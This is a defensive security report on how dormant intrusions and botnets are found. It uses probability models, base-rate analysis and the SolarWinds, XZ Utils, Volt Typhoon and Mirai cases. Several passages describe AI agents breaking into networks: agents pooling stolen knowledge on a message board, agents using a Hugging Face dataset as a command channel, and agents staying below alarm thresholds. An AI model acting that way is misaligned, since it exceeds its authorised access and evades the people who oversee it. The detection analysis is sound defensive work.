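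Footholds with different code may still share a command channel, a set of stolen passwords, a payment account or the model that directs them, and s depends on whichever of these helps defenders the most. OpenAI's agents worked on different targets, but anyone who read their message board could have found most of them. Agents can avoid a common channel only by giving up some of the coordination that makes a network useful.

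A device may hold records of the machine that infected it and of those it infected, even if the compromised devices share no common fingerprint. Wang, Chen and Chen (2010), in *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure*, simulated a botnet in which examining a device reveals only these neighbours. Examining a random 3.125% of the devices exposed 9.10% of the botnet, or about three devices for each one examined. In a network of 10,000 devices, that is an s of roughly 0.0002. Examining the same number of devices, but choosing those that had infected the most others, exposed 22.36%, because a few infected devices infect many others and half infect none. To do this, defenders would first have to find out which devices had infected the most others.

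### False alarms

A detector that flags suspicious devices raises p only if somebody investigates what it flags. Suppose defenders check 1,000,000 devices, of which an intruder has compromised 100. The detector catches 99% of the compromised devices and wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy ones. It raises 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real. Most alarms are false, even though the detector is accurate by ordinary standards, because healthy devices outnumber compromised ones by almost 10,000 to 1. Overlooking this imbalance is called the base-rate fallacy.

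*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to computer security. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged about 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

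Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found little improvement. The paper assumed a typical false-alarm rate of 0.37% and a network receiving 2.5 terabytes of data a day, a figure from 2011. Checking each packet of data separately would produce more than 440,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. No organisation would run a detector that way, so security teams turn the sensitivity down, and a foothold that does almost nothing is probably among the first things they stop detecting.

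Intruders who live off the land are especially hard to detect because administrators use the same commands for legitimate work. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a malicious-command detector that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They preferred having analysts review these alarms to using a stricter detector that would have missed more intrusions.

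Whether anyone can check all 1,100 alarms depends on who owns the devices. One analyst checking 12 an hour would need a little over two working weeks, which a company could manage for an occasional sweep. The owners of a million home routers have no analyst to do this. A second test helps greatly if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If it were equally accurate, it would reduce the 1,100 alarms to about 98 real ones and one false one. An AI model that sorts alerts could serve as the second test, but if the same harmless oddities trigger both tests, most of the false alarms will remain.

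### Many attackers against layered defences

Before it can sit idle, every foothold requires a break-in, and a well-defended organisation has several chances to notice one. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) models these chances in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026). An organisation has n layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. Each layer fails against a given attempt with probability q. (Lohn writes p for this, but it is unrelated to the monthly chance of discovery.)

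Lohn begins with attackers who each make one attempt and learn nothing from it. An attacker gets through all the layers with probability q^n, so the chance that at least one of A attackers succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q^n)^A

With ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attackers succeeds would be about 0.1%. Keeping that chance the same against a thousand times as many attackers would take only about eight more layers, because each new layer multiplies every attacker's chance by 0.43. The number of attackers matters this much only if their attempts are truly different. An ordinary botnet repeats one technique, so a defence that stops the first attempt usually stops the rest.

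Layers can also work by delaying an attacker, which gives defenders more time to detect it. If defenders detect an attacker at a rate λ and each layer takes a time τ to overcome, the attacker gets through all n layers undetected with probability e^(−λτn). If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ and this probability stay the same, but a faster attacker can make more attempts per year.

Lohn then considers attackers who learn. Each keeps trying a layer until it gives way, and from then on that layer stays open to that attacker. On average, this takes (1 − q)/q failed attempts per layer, or n(1 − q)/q in all. Defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d and miss it with probability u = 1 − d. When they do detect an attacker, they remove it and repair everything it has broken. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is then:

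1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − q)/q))^A

Lohn works an example with 100,000 attackers, 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The chance of a breach is below 5%, and doubling the detection rate to 10% cuts it to about 1 in 100 million. Lohn's rule of thumb is that nd/q should exceed the natural logarithm of A by more than 1, and preferably by a few. Since a logarithm grows slowly, modest improvements in detection can offset very large increases in the number of attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude from this that detection should be a priority.

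The example is too optimistic because the formula gives every attacker the average number of failures. Some attackers will be lucky and need far fewer, and among 100,000 attackers, those are the ones who get through. On each attempt at a layer, an attacker breaks it with probability q, or fails unnoticed with probability u(1 − q) and tries again. The chance of eventually passing one layer undetected is q/(1 − u(1 − q)), and the chance of passing n layers is that number to the power n. With Lohn's figures, the chance of at least one breach rises from under 5% to about 99%, and defenders would need 22 layers to bring it back below 5%.

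Lohn's conclusion about detection still holds after this correction, but in a weaker form. With 15 layers, raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% now reduces the chance of a breach from about 99% to about 1%. That is far higher than 1 in 100 million, but few other improvements would reduce the chance as much.

The OpenAI agents of 2026 did not fit two of the model's other assumptions. Lohn assumes that attackers keep what they learn to themselves for fear that defenders would listen in, but the agents shared it on their message board. Lohn also assumes that a single detection leads defenders to repair every broken layer, whereas the alert at OpenAI on June 27 did not even stop the tests. The model also ignores the fact that patching a flaw one attacker used shuts out everyone else who relied on it, a simplification that favours the attackers.

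An attacker's chance of success depends partly on how similar the defences are to each other, and how similar the attackers are. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) adds a factor for defences that tend to fail together. If every layer after the first is 1.5 times as likely to fail once the earlier ones have, an attacker's chance of beating the ten weak layers rises from about 1 in 4,600 to 1 in 120. Similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among defences hurts, because whatever stops one attacker is likely to stop the next. Agents that adapt each attempt would remove much of that advantage. Lohn sounded less hopeful in a December 2025 opinion piece, which CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises as a warning that layered defence could break down against adaptive attackers operating on a large scale.

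The model also covers only the period up to entry. An intruder who has passed the last layer and gone quiet makes no more attempts for defenders to detect, so the chance of discovering that foothold falls back to p. Defenders are therefore most likely to detect a network while it is still growing.

### Unwatched devices and unexplained signals

The discovery formula assumes that footholds are discovered independently, but if they share an implant, whether security tools can recognise it affects them all. Suppose there is an equal chance that the tools can recognise the implant, giving a p of 2 in 100,000, or cannot recognise it at all. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but for 10,000 footholds the chance of discovery within a year falls from 70% to about 45%, and it never passes 50% however long the network waits. High similarity therefore makes the first discovery less certain, though more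 useful to defenders if it happens.

Many devices also have nobody watching them. If nine in ten of the 10,000 footholds are on neglected routers and cameras whose p is practically zero, only 1,000 count towards the formula, and the yearly chance of discovery drops from 70% to 11%. Monitoring from outside has a similar gap. *Darknet-Based Inference of Internet Worm Temporal Characteristics* (2010) calculates the chance that a monitor of unused internet addresses misses an infected machine, using a formula of the same form as the one for discovery. This chance shrinks with every probe the machine sends, so the monitor soon detects a busy worm but never detects a machine that sends no probes.

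The chance of discovery can also depend on which tools the intruder uses. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) notes that Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign only because the attackers used its platform, where a team was looking for abuse.

Defenders with limited resources may have to choose which group of devices to watch. *A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* finds that when a disease spreads between two connected groups, such as hosts and the insects that infect them, inspectors usually do best to sample only one. That advice is a poor guide against an intelligent intruder who, unlike a disease, could learn which devices defenders watch and avoid them.

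Finally, p is the chance that somebody both notices a foothold and understands it, and the two can be months apart. Gao and colleagues' teams first noticed Crackonosh because a different port became busy every day, and no known service used it. Each infected computer was almost invisible on its own, sending at most one packet a week to the smaller of the two blocks of addresses the teams monitored. Together, the infected computers made the day's port first or second by number of senders on each of seven days in September 2022. The teams identified Crackonosh only after site security staff confirmed that some of the computers were mining cryptocurrency, which led the teams to Avast's description of it.

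Patterns like this are easy to see in a large network but may disappear in a small one. An analyst can examine perhaps 100 leads in a day, which is enough to reach a botnet ranked 20th but not one ranked 500th. As Crackonosh shrank, unrelated traffic became more likely to push it down the list. For discoveries of this kind, the chance therefore falls faster than in the formula as the network gets smaller.

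It may be easier to improve how well people understand what they notice than to help them notice more. Suppose that each month people notice 1 in 10,000 footholds and correctly explain a tenth of those, which gives the p of 1 in 100,000 used above. If they could explain half instead, the mean wait for the first discovery in a network of 10,000 footholds would fall from ten months to two, without new sensors. On the German wiki, people noticed the agents' posts within days but took months to understand them.

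## Finding a dormant implant inside one organisation

An organisation can search its own systems before anything has gone wrong, a practice security staff call threat hunting. A search makes every foothold it covers more likely to be found. It usually starts with checks that take little effort on every machine, then moves to more laborious ones on a few.

Three cases show how hard it can be to find a dormant implant. In 2020, investigators found one that the software company SolarWinds had unknowingly sent to thousands of customers. In 2024, an engineer found a backdoor (a hidden way in) in XZ Utils, a free compression tool used in most versions of Linux. Since 2021, investigators have also been finding that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, had access to American power and water companies. All three intrusions could have passed most of the usual checks,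 but each left a trace that at least one check could detect.

### Devices, software and logins

The search starts with a list of every device and account, because staff can't check a router they don't know about. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly report of a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, advises organisations to scan their networks for equipment missing from the list. A scan can expose a computer that an intruder has added, and a review of accounts can expose an administrator login that belongs to no employee. The scan takes little effort, but somebody has to find an owner for every unexplained entry and keep the list current. Neither check will expose an intruder who uses only devices and accounts that belong there.

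Staff then check the fingerprint of each installed file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, against that of the maker's original. This is quick for common software but slow for programs the organisation wrote itself, and it fails if an intruder has tampered with the maker's own copy, because the fingerprints will still match. Staff can also look for genuine files in odd places. Volt Typhoon put an outdated copy of a Windows file in a folder where it did not belong, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (advisory AA24-038A, 2024), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied governments.

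An implant that has to survive a restart needs something to start it again, such as a scheduled task or a background service. Staff can collect these entries from every computer and rank them by how many machines have each one. If 4,998 of 5,000 laptops start the same programs and the other two start something extra, those two are worth investigating. Most rare entries are harmless, so the main drawback is the time analysts spend explaining them.

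A single snapshot can miss an entry that changes only briefly. The SolarWinds intruders altered existing scheduled tasks to run their own tools and then restored the originals, according to *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) by FireEye, the security firm that discovered the implant. FireEye recommends recording changes to tasks over time. Those records won't reveal an implant inside a legitimate program that starts anyway, or a foothold that is only a stolen password.

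The login review is for finding stolen passwords in use. CISA advises checking when, where, how often and for how long each account logs in. The same user logging in from two distant cities within an hour is an obvious warning sign. A less obvious one, according to FireEye, is a single computer logging in to many others under many different accounts, which is uncommon in normal business. CISA also advises investigating every record of a cleared security log, because administrators seldom have a reason to clear one.

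Staff need a record of normal logins to recognise an unusual one, and CISA says many organisations don't have one. Careful intruders also try to look normal. The SolarWinds intruders mostly connected from rented servers in the victim's own country, and Volt Typhoon may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours.

Such disguises can leave traces. The SolarWinds intruders named their servers after computers in the victim's network so that the names would look familiar, but FireEye found that these names were visible in internet-wide scans. An organisation could therefore search the scan results for its own computer names, find servers that were falsely using them, and look for those servers' addresses in its login records.

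### Beacons in outgoing traffic

An implant that waits for orders usually has to check for them, and each check can leave an entry in the organisation's log of outgoing connections. Analysts group these connections by computer and destination, then look at the timing of the contacts and how rare the destination is.

People visit websites in bursts separated by long pauses, while a program on a timer makes contact at nearly equal intervals. A simple measure of regularity is the standard deviation of the gaps between contacts divided by their mean. Perfectly regular contacts score 0, and contacts at completely random moments score about 1.

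Regular contact with an outside server is weak evidence of an implant on its own, since software that fetches updates or checks the time also runs on a timer. But hundreds of the organisation's computers will contact the same update server. If only one machine contacts a destination, and it does so on a schedule, an analyst has reason to investigate.

Implants often vary their timing to look less regular. Once the SolarWinds implant had a server to contact, its operators could set the delay between contacts, and the implant varied each delay by up to 10% either way. If the delays were spread evenly across that range, they would score about 0.06, which is still nearly regular. While looking for a server, the implant could wait from 30 to 120 minutes, which gives a score of about 0.35. That is harder to separate from ordinary traffic, so rarity becomes the more useful clue.

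Slow beacons also need long records. The table gives the approximate number of contacts that an organisation would have on file.

| Beacon | In 90 days of logs | In a year of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 2,160 | 8,760 |
| Daily | 90 | 365 |
| Weekly | 13 | 52 |
| Monthly | 3 | 12 |

A weekly beacon leaves about 13 contacts in 90 days of logs, which is enough to establish a pattern. If a computer contacted an ordinary website at random moments, averaging once a week, the chance that any one gap would fall within 10% of a week is about 7%, and the chance that all 12 gaps would is less than one in a trillion. A monthly beacon leaves only two gaps in the same period. Random contacts averaging once a month would produce two gaps that regular about once in 180 cases, so among 10,000 rarely visited destinations, more than 50 would look like monthly beacons by chance.

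Old logs also matter after someone else discovers an implant. On December 13, 2020, FireEye published the internet domain that the SolarWinds implant contacted. A customer with 90 days of logs could check for contacts back to September 14, but the implant had been circulating since March. If the implant had made contact only in the spring, the customer would have found nothing and might have concluded that its network was safe.

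Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, rather than the standard 90 days, which it calls insufficient. Even a year is a little short for BRICKSTORM, a stealthy implant found on network equipment, which took an average of 393 days to discover after a break-in. Storage costs little if the organisation keeps only the time, addresses and amount of data for each connection. It should send these records to a separate system at once, so that an intruder on the original machine cannot erase them.

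Beacon detection works poorly when the destination is popular. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used one of the company's own public datasets as their command channel, and at many AI companies a connection to Hugging Face would look routine. Other footholds send no beacon because they wait for an outside connection. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that AI-powered malware could operate inside a network with little or no command channel. It could analyse files where they are and send out only what matters, leaving less traffic to detect.

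### Programs that run only in memory

The last step is to examine the computer's working memory. Some implants keep their main program off the disk, so a search of stored files cannot find it. On at least one victim's system, the SolarWinds intruders used TEARDROP, a program that ran only in memory and loaded a remote-control tool. TEARDROP shared no code with any malware FireEye had seen before, so a list of fingerprints of known malware would not have helped.

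Specialists copy the memory of a running machine and look for programs with no matching file on disk, or for code inside a legitimate program that its maker did not put there. They have to make the copy before the machine restarts, because a restart wipes the memory. A copy can run to many gigabytes and take hours to interpret, so most organisations only do this for machines that an earlier check has flagged. A stolen password that nobody is using leaves nothing in memory to find.

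### SolarWinds

Orion is a SolarWinds product that administrators use to monitor their networks. Intruders were inside SolarWinds by January 2019 at the latest, according to the company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. They tampered with the automated process that turns source code into finished software, without changing the stored source code. They tested the method with harmless code in October 2019, then inserted an implant into updates released between March and June 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded them.

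The implant, which FireEye named SUNBURST, waited for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days before doing anything, so a customer who tested the update for a week would have seen nothing unusual. It then checked for security and analysis tools and delayed its work if it found certain ones. Its first outbound messages identified the organisation, and the operators could reply with an instruction to continue or to shut down permanently. When the implant exchanged data, it imitated Orion's own traffic.

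SolarWinds estimates from a sample of internet look-up records that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the operators, or at most about one in 180 downloads. SecurityWeek reports a similar US government count of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Some customers never installed the update, or installed it on a server without internet access. On many of the other servers, the implant stayed dormant even though the operators could have used it.

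At least two organisations came close to finding the implant in SolarWinds' Orion software. According to reporting summarised in Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, the US Department of Justice noticed in late May 2020 that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system. SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw in their code and found none. ReversingLabs recounts that the department bought Orion in August. The security company Palo Alto Networks says that its Orion server contacted the intruders' domain on September 29 and that its security software blocked a malicious program six days later, but the campaign stayed hidden for two more months.

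In late November, an alert at FireEye showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People do this whenever they buy a new phone, but a member of the security team followed up and found that the employee had not registered it. In his congressional testimony, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (Mandia, 2021), FireEye's chief executive says this was how the company learned that somebody had broken in.

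Finding out how the attackers had got in took much longer. Almost 100 people worked on the investigation, most with some 10,000 hours of experience, according to Mandia's Senate testimony, printed in the Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022). After following every other lead, the team was left with an Orion server that showed the earliest signs of the intrusion. The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them programs, and the team had to work through more than a million lines of machine-level code. Mandia called it the last place anyone would look. Investigators with AI agents, like those Hugging Face used on its own logs in 2026, might find the source sooner, but they would still need a reason to take apart software that had a valid signature.

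Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports that the intruders were in the network for several months, but were active for about three hours on one day and then silent for a week. Such brief activity gave FireEye few chances to notice them.

FireEye made the discovery because it had set up the alert in advance and its staff took it seriously. An AI agent registering a phone would have triggered the same alert. An agent that ran thousands of intrusions this way would have to get past login codes thousands of times, which would give defenders many chances to catch it.

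But the intruders registered the phone because they wanted to use FireEye's systems. On servers where they had taken no further step, they had registered no phone for anyone to notice. Mandia says that victims had no idea until law enforcement or a business partner told them. If the operators had kept all their footholds in reserve and stolen nothing, this alert would never have occurred. The best remaining chance of detection would have been the implant's outgoing traffic, which the Justice Department noticed but could not explain.

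SolarWinds has since started building each product in three separate environments, with different login details for each, and comparing the results. An intruder who tampers with only one of them will cause a mismatch. Customers cannot run this check without the source code, so they rely on the supplier to do it.

### XZ Utils

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor by accident while investigating odd symptoms on computers running the development version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux. Freund reported it on March 29 in a public message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Remote logins through a program called SSH were using too much processing power, and a tool that checks how programs use memory was reporting errors. Freund traced both symptoms to liblzma, a part of XZ Utils, and at first suspected that somebody had tampered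 with Debian's copy, but the backdoor was in the XZ project's own releases.

bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor* puts the login delay at half a second and describes a two-year campaign to gain the project's trust. The attacker wore down the volunteer who maintained it with fake bug reports, while apparent members of the community pressed for extra maintainers.

The first compromised release came out in late February and a second on March 9, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*. Most of the malicious code was in the public code repository, disguised as test files. Another part was only in the packaged release that Linux distributors download, so anyone who read the public code would have seen nothing wrong. Somebody noticed the memory errors on February 24, just after the first release, but Freund didn't explain them until 34 days later.

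This backdoor was much quieter than SUNBURST because it sent no beacon and waited for a login attempt that carried its owner's secret key. A contributor to the oss-sec mailing list worked out that it behaved like normal software for anyone without that key, so defenders could not write a reliable program to scan the internet for it. An organisation with a complete software list could still quickly check which version of XZ Utils each computer had.

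The discovery was mostly luck. Freund had the skill to trace a small anomaly to its source, but no procedure required anyone to investigate a half-second delay. A planned check could have worked. The packaged release contained material that was not in the public code, and Linux distributors would have found it if they had built the software from the public code and compared it with the release. Some legitimate projects also add files at the packaging stage, so somebody would still have had to explain each difference.

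An AI agent might not have left the same trace. The delay was a defect in the attacker's work, and an agent that tested its code on many systems could have found and removed it before release. If the agent used the same hiding place, the public code and the release would still differ. Comparing builds is therefore a more dependable defence than watching for slower software. An agent could also take part in several projects at once for years, since waiting would take it little effort.

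### Volt Typhoon

The SolarWinds and XZ implants were malicious code that defenders could find and remove, but Volt Typhoon mostly works without malicious code. CISA reports that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years, mainly by logging in with valid accounts. Its targets were communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories. Because this choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis. China denies involvement.

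The group usually enters through a flaw in a router, firewall or remote-access device. It obtains an administrator's password, then copies the database that stores the scrambled passwords of all users on a Windows network, so that it can crack them elsewhere. After that it does very little. In one case it probably copied the database from three servers over four years, apparently to keep its stolen passwords current. At one water utility, it moved between servers over nine months until it reached one close to the control systems. Connections saved on that server may have given it access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

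OODA Loop's *Microsoft, CISA, NSA, FBI and the Five Eyes* (2023) recounts that Microsoft found the campaign while investigating an intrusion at an American port, and traced the activity to other networks. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure* dates the first traces to 2021 and places the port in Houston. The public warning came in May 2023. Microsoft investigated deliberately, but it found the other victims only because one intrusion had already been discovered.

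In November 2023, the FBI called the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department, a small utility, to say that its network was compromised, according to the utility's general manager. The department, which was installing security tools for its control systems at the time, had not found the intrusion itself. The intruders had probably been there since February, and ITPro's *300 days under the radar* puts their access at more than 300 days.

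CISA suggests that organisations that suspect a similar intrusion start with records that are less likely to have expired or been erased by the group. Windows keeps certain application logs longer than its security logs, and some of their entries can show that somebody copied the password database. A 90-day log covers only about a twentieth of a five-year intrusion, so investigators may see the latest copying but have no record of the break-in.

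The advisory also recommends a tool that estimates a connection's round-trip time. Volt Typhoon relayed its connections through hijacked office routers, part of a botnet that the US government later disrupted, so a login could appear to come from an ordinary local address. Careful timing can reveal the delay that a relay adds between the apparent source and the real one. Many legitimate services also use relays, so such a delay only justifies further investigation.

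An agent that lived off the land would leave much the same evidence as a human intruder, because it would still have to log in, move between servers and renew its stolen passwords. Volt Typhoon studies each organisation's staff, equipment and habits before it breaks in, which limits how many targets a human team can handle. Agents could do that research for many more organisations at once, so there could be more victims. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that agents could keep their activity below the level that triggers alarms, and blend in with AI tools that the organisation has installed.

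The search for Volt Typhoon is unfinished. In 2026, Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos (not Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute), said that the group was still breaking into American utilities and that there were compromised sites "we will never find". Lee thinks several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group but many water utilities never will, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Dragos has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells the kind of monitoring those utilities lack, but Littleton's experience supports the claim. Dragos found security monitoring of any kind on fewer than 10% of industrial control networks, according to daily.dev's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks*, a summary of press coverage.

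### Devices that cannot run security software

Security software on an ordinary laptop records which programs start and what they do, but routers, firewalls, remote-access devices and cameras usually cannot run it. Mandiant describes intruders who exploit this by carrying out almost a whole operation from network equipment, without touching the well-monitored computers behind it. They can use a router's built-in functions to copy passing traffic and read any unprotected passwords in it.

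These devices are also hard to examine afterwards. They have little storage, so old records disappear quickly, and taking them offline may cut the organisation's own connection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that investigators often have too little evidence to confirm that an intruder was there. Restarting a suspicious router can destroy what evidence there is without removing the implant, because BRICKSTORM routinely survives a restart.

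Defenders have to watch such a device mainly from outside. They can send its logs to a central system as it produces them and record its traffic at a neighbouring point in the network. CISA advises organisations that find signs of an intruder to check both a network device's current settings and the stored settings it would load at its next restart, since an intruder could have changed either. If the manufacturer publishes fingerprints of the device's built-in software, staff can use them to compare the installed copy with the original.

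Cameras are in one respect easier to monitor than laptops because they do few things. A security camera might send video to a recorder and fetch updates from its maker. If it tries to log in to a file server, staff need little or no statistical analysis to see that something is wrong. Putting cameras on a separate part of the network makes such attempts easier to block and record.

These measures need skilled staff and can still fail. An intruder who controls a router can falsify its logs, and a dormant implant may add nothing to the router's normal traffic. Replacing old equipment that no longer gets security fixes is often cheaper than investigating it, but few households or small offices will do even that. In April 2026, CISA and its partners warned that Chinese state-backed groups, including Volt Typhoon, were operating through networks of hijacked home and small-office devices (Bloomberg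 Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026).

Large data centres have similar gaps. Standard security tools often do not work on hypervisors, the software that lets one physical machine run many virtual computers. Mandiant has seen intruders create their own virtual computers on hypervisors, and copy the virtual disks of others without logging in to them. The security software's records would omit the computers that intruders created, so staff have to compare those records with the hypervisor's list.

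### Published dwell times and the intrusions they omit

Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got jobs under false pretences. Victims first found the evidence themselves in 52% of all cases and learned of the intrusion from an outside party, such as the police or a security company, in 34%. In the remaining 14%, the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom.

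Attackers who are holding a network in reserve have no reason to announce it. Excluding intrusions that the attackers announced, victims found about 60% themselves and learned of the other 40% from outsiders. longform.social, which reposts a summary of the report, gives a median dwell time of 9 days for intrusions the victim found and 25 days for those an outsider reported. The difference may arise because outside warnings arrive late, but it may also be because they concern quieter intrusions that the victim would never have found.

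Median dwell time covers only discovered intrusions, so it omits those still hidden, however long they have lasted. This can make the median far too low. Suppose intruders break into 250 organisations on the same day. In 100 cases they are careless, and defenders find them within a few weeks, with a median of 14 days. In the other 150 they are quiet, and each has a 1% chance of discovery per month. After a year, defenders have found all the careless intruders and about 17 of the quiet ones, and the median for these 117 cases is only slightly above 14 days. The median for all 250 would be about 18 months.

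For the same reason, a rising median can be good news. When defenders get better at finding old footholds, they add long dwell times to the figures. Mandiant attributes most of the increase from 11 to 14 days to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers, but it is unclear from the figures alone whether such cases became more common or investigators got better at finding them.

An organisation can test how well it detects hidden footholds by planting some itself. Mandiant recommends hiring testers who imitate real intruders and timing how long the security team takes to notice them. If testers leave 20 harmless, dormant footholds and the team finds six within three months, each foothold has about an 11% chance of being found in a given month. This estimate takes into account the 14 footholds the team missed, whereas published dwell times cover only intrusions that were found. It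 is probably still too high, because testers use methods they already know, which the team may have learned to expect.

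## Finding a network of infected devices from the outside

Most hijacked routers and cameras belong to people who will never examine them. Researchers can still find these devices from the outside, because an intruder has to use the internet to recruit them, send them commands and attack with them. Each method detects one of these three kinds of traffic, so a method that works well on an active botnet may find nothing when the botnet is dormant.

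Researchers measure the size of a network in two ways. The live population is the number of devices in contact with the controller at one time. The footprint is the number the intruder has ever compromised, including those that owners have since repaired or thrown away. Journalists often report one figure without saying which it is.

### Unused addresses and honeypots: Mirai

A network telescope is a large block of internet addresses that no device uses. Nobody has a good reason to contact them, so much of what arrives comes from scanning programs, which try one address after another in search of vulnerable devices. Researchers record the arriving packets, look for a feature that only one program's packets share, and count the senders of those packets.

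This method suited Mirai because each infected camera or router contacted random addresses across the internet and, where a device answered, tried to log in with common factory passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed its growth using a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. A packet that opens a connection carries a sequence number, which is normally random, but Mirai set it equal to the address it was contacting. Other packets would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion times, so the researchers expected about 86 accidental matches in seven months of data, but they recorded 116.2 billion matching packets.

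On August 1, 2016, somebody scanned the internet from a single server for about two hours. Roughly 40 minutes later, infected devices began scanning too. There were 834 within the first minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September. It briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after a variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February.

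These figures are for devices active at one time, based on those scanning at the start of each hour. Over the whole seven months, Mirai's packets came from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the peak, largely because internet providers keep giving the same device new addresses. MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016) counted 72,000 addresses in 12 hours with a separate set of sensors. That count included only a sample of the infected devices, because a device scanning the internet takes a long time to reach any particular sensor.

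The telescope covered about one in 840 of the addresses that Mirai tried. A device that sent 10,000 probes would reach the telescope about 12 times on average and would almost certainly appear in the data. One that sent 100 probes would have about an 11% chance of appearing. A dormant network would appear only if its members probed random addresses to find one another, as Crackonosh's did.

Even an intruder who is still recruiting devices may not need to scan widely. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes QScan, a scanning system run by a Chinese contractor group called QTFY. QScan fed a database of nearly a decade of internet scans, which the group could search for vulnerable devices whenever a new flaw became known. A network telescope monitors addresses that have no devices, so attacks on addresses chosen from such a database would never reach it.

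Unlike a telescope, a honeypot can supply a copy of the implant. Antonakakis and colleagues set up decoys that imitated vulnerable smart devices, kept whatever software intruders tried to install, and blocked other outgoing traffic so the decoys could not harm anyone. In about four months, the decoys logged 80,000 connection attempts and collected 151 different programs, 141 of them versions of Mirai. Samples from other collections brought the number of Mirai versions to 1,028, and these contained the domain names of 67 command servers.

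Once analysts understand an implant, they can write a program that imitates it. Akamai, a company that carries and protects web traffic, ran one that requested commands from Mirai's servers as an infected device would. In five months it received 64,000 attack commands, which came to 15,194 separate attacks after the researchers removed repeats. A dormant network would send no attack commands, but the connection would still show that the command server was running.

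A honeypot can only catch a network that is still infecting new devices, so one set up today will miss a network that stopped growing last year. A malware sample captured earlier is still useful because it shows where the implant will check for commands.

### Domain lookups

An implant often finds its command server through a domain name, which the intruder can point to a new machine if defenders shut down the old one. To connect, the device must look up the server's current address, usually through its internet provider's name server. The provider's records can show how often its customers looked up a given name and when they started.

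Antonakakis and colleagues started with the domain names and IP addresses they had found inside Mirai samples. They checked which addresses each name had pointed to, then which other names had pointed to those addresses, and repeated the process. They found 33 groups of command servers that shared no names or addresses, which suggests that several operators were running rival versions. At one large American provider, the busiest group drew 61,440 lookups in a day. One device may look up a name many times, so this figure roughly indicates the group's relative size, not the number of devices in it.

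The lookups began long before the attacks. For one group, which later attacked a Liberian telecoms company, the first lookup was on August 1, 86 days before the first recorded attack. The researchers' data began that same day, so the lookups may have started earlier. But the researchers needed samples of the implant to know which names to search for, and they did not obtain one of that group's until October 24, two days before that attack.

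Lumen, an American company that runs a large part of the internet's long-distance network, says it can often detect botnets recruiting devices and changing servers days or weeks before they attack any one organisation. Lumen sells security services based on this ability. The Mirai records support its claim about timing, but they don't show that anyone could have recognised the suspicious names without a sample of the malware.

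DNS lookups continue while a network is dormant if its implants keep checking a domain name for orders. The lookups stop if the implants use fixed IP addresses or wait for someone to contact them.

### Sinkholes: Torpig

A sinkhole gives a better count because infected devices contact the defenders' server directly. Defenders set one up either by persuading the company that registered a domain name to redirect it, or by registering the name before the intruder does.

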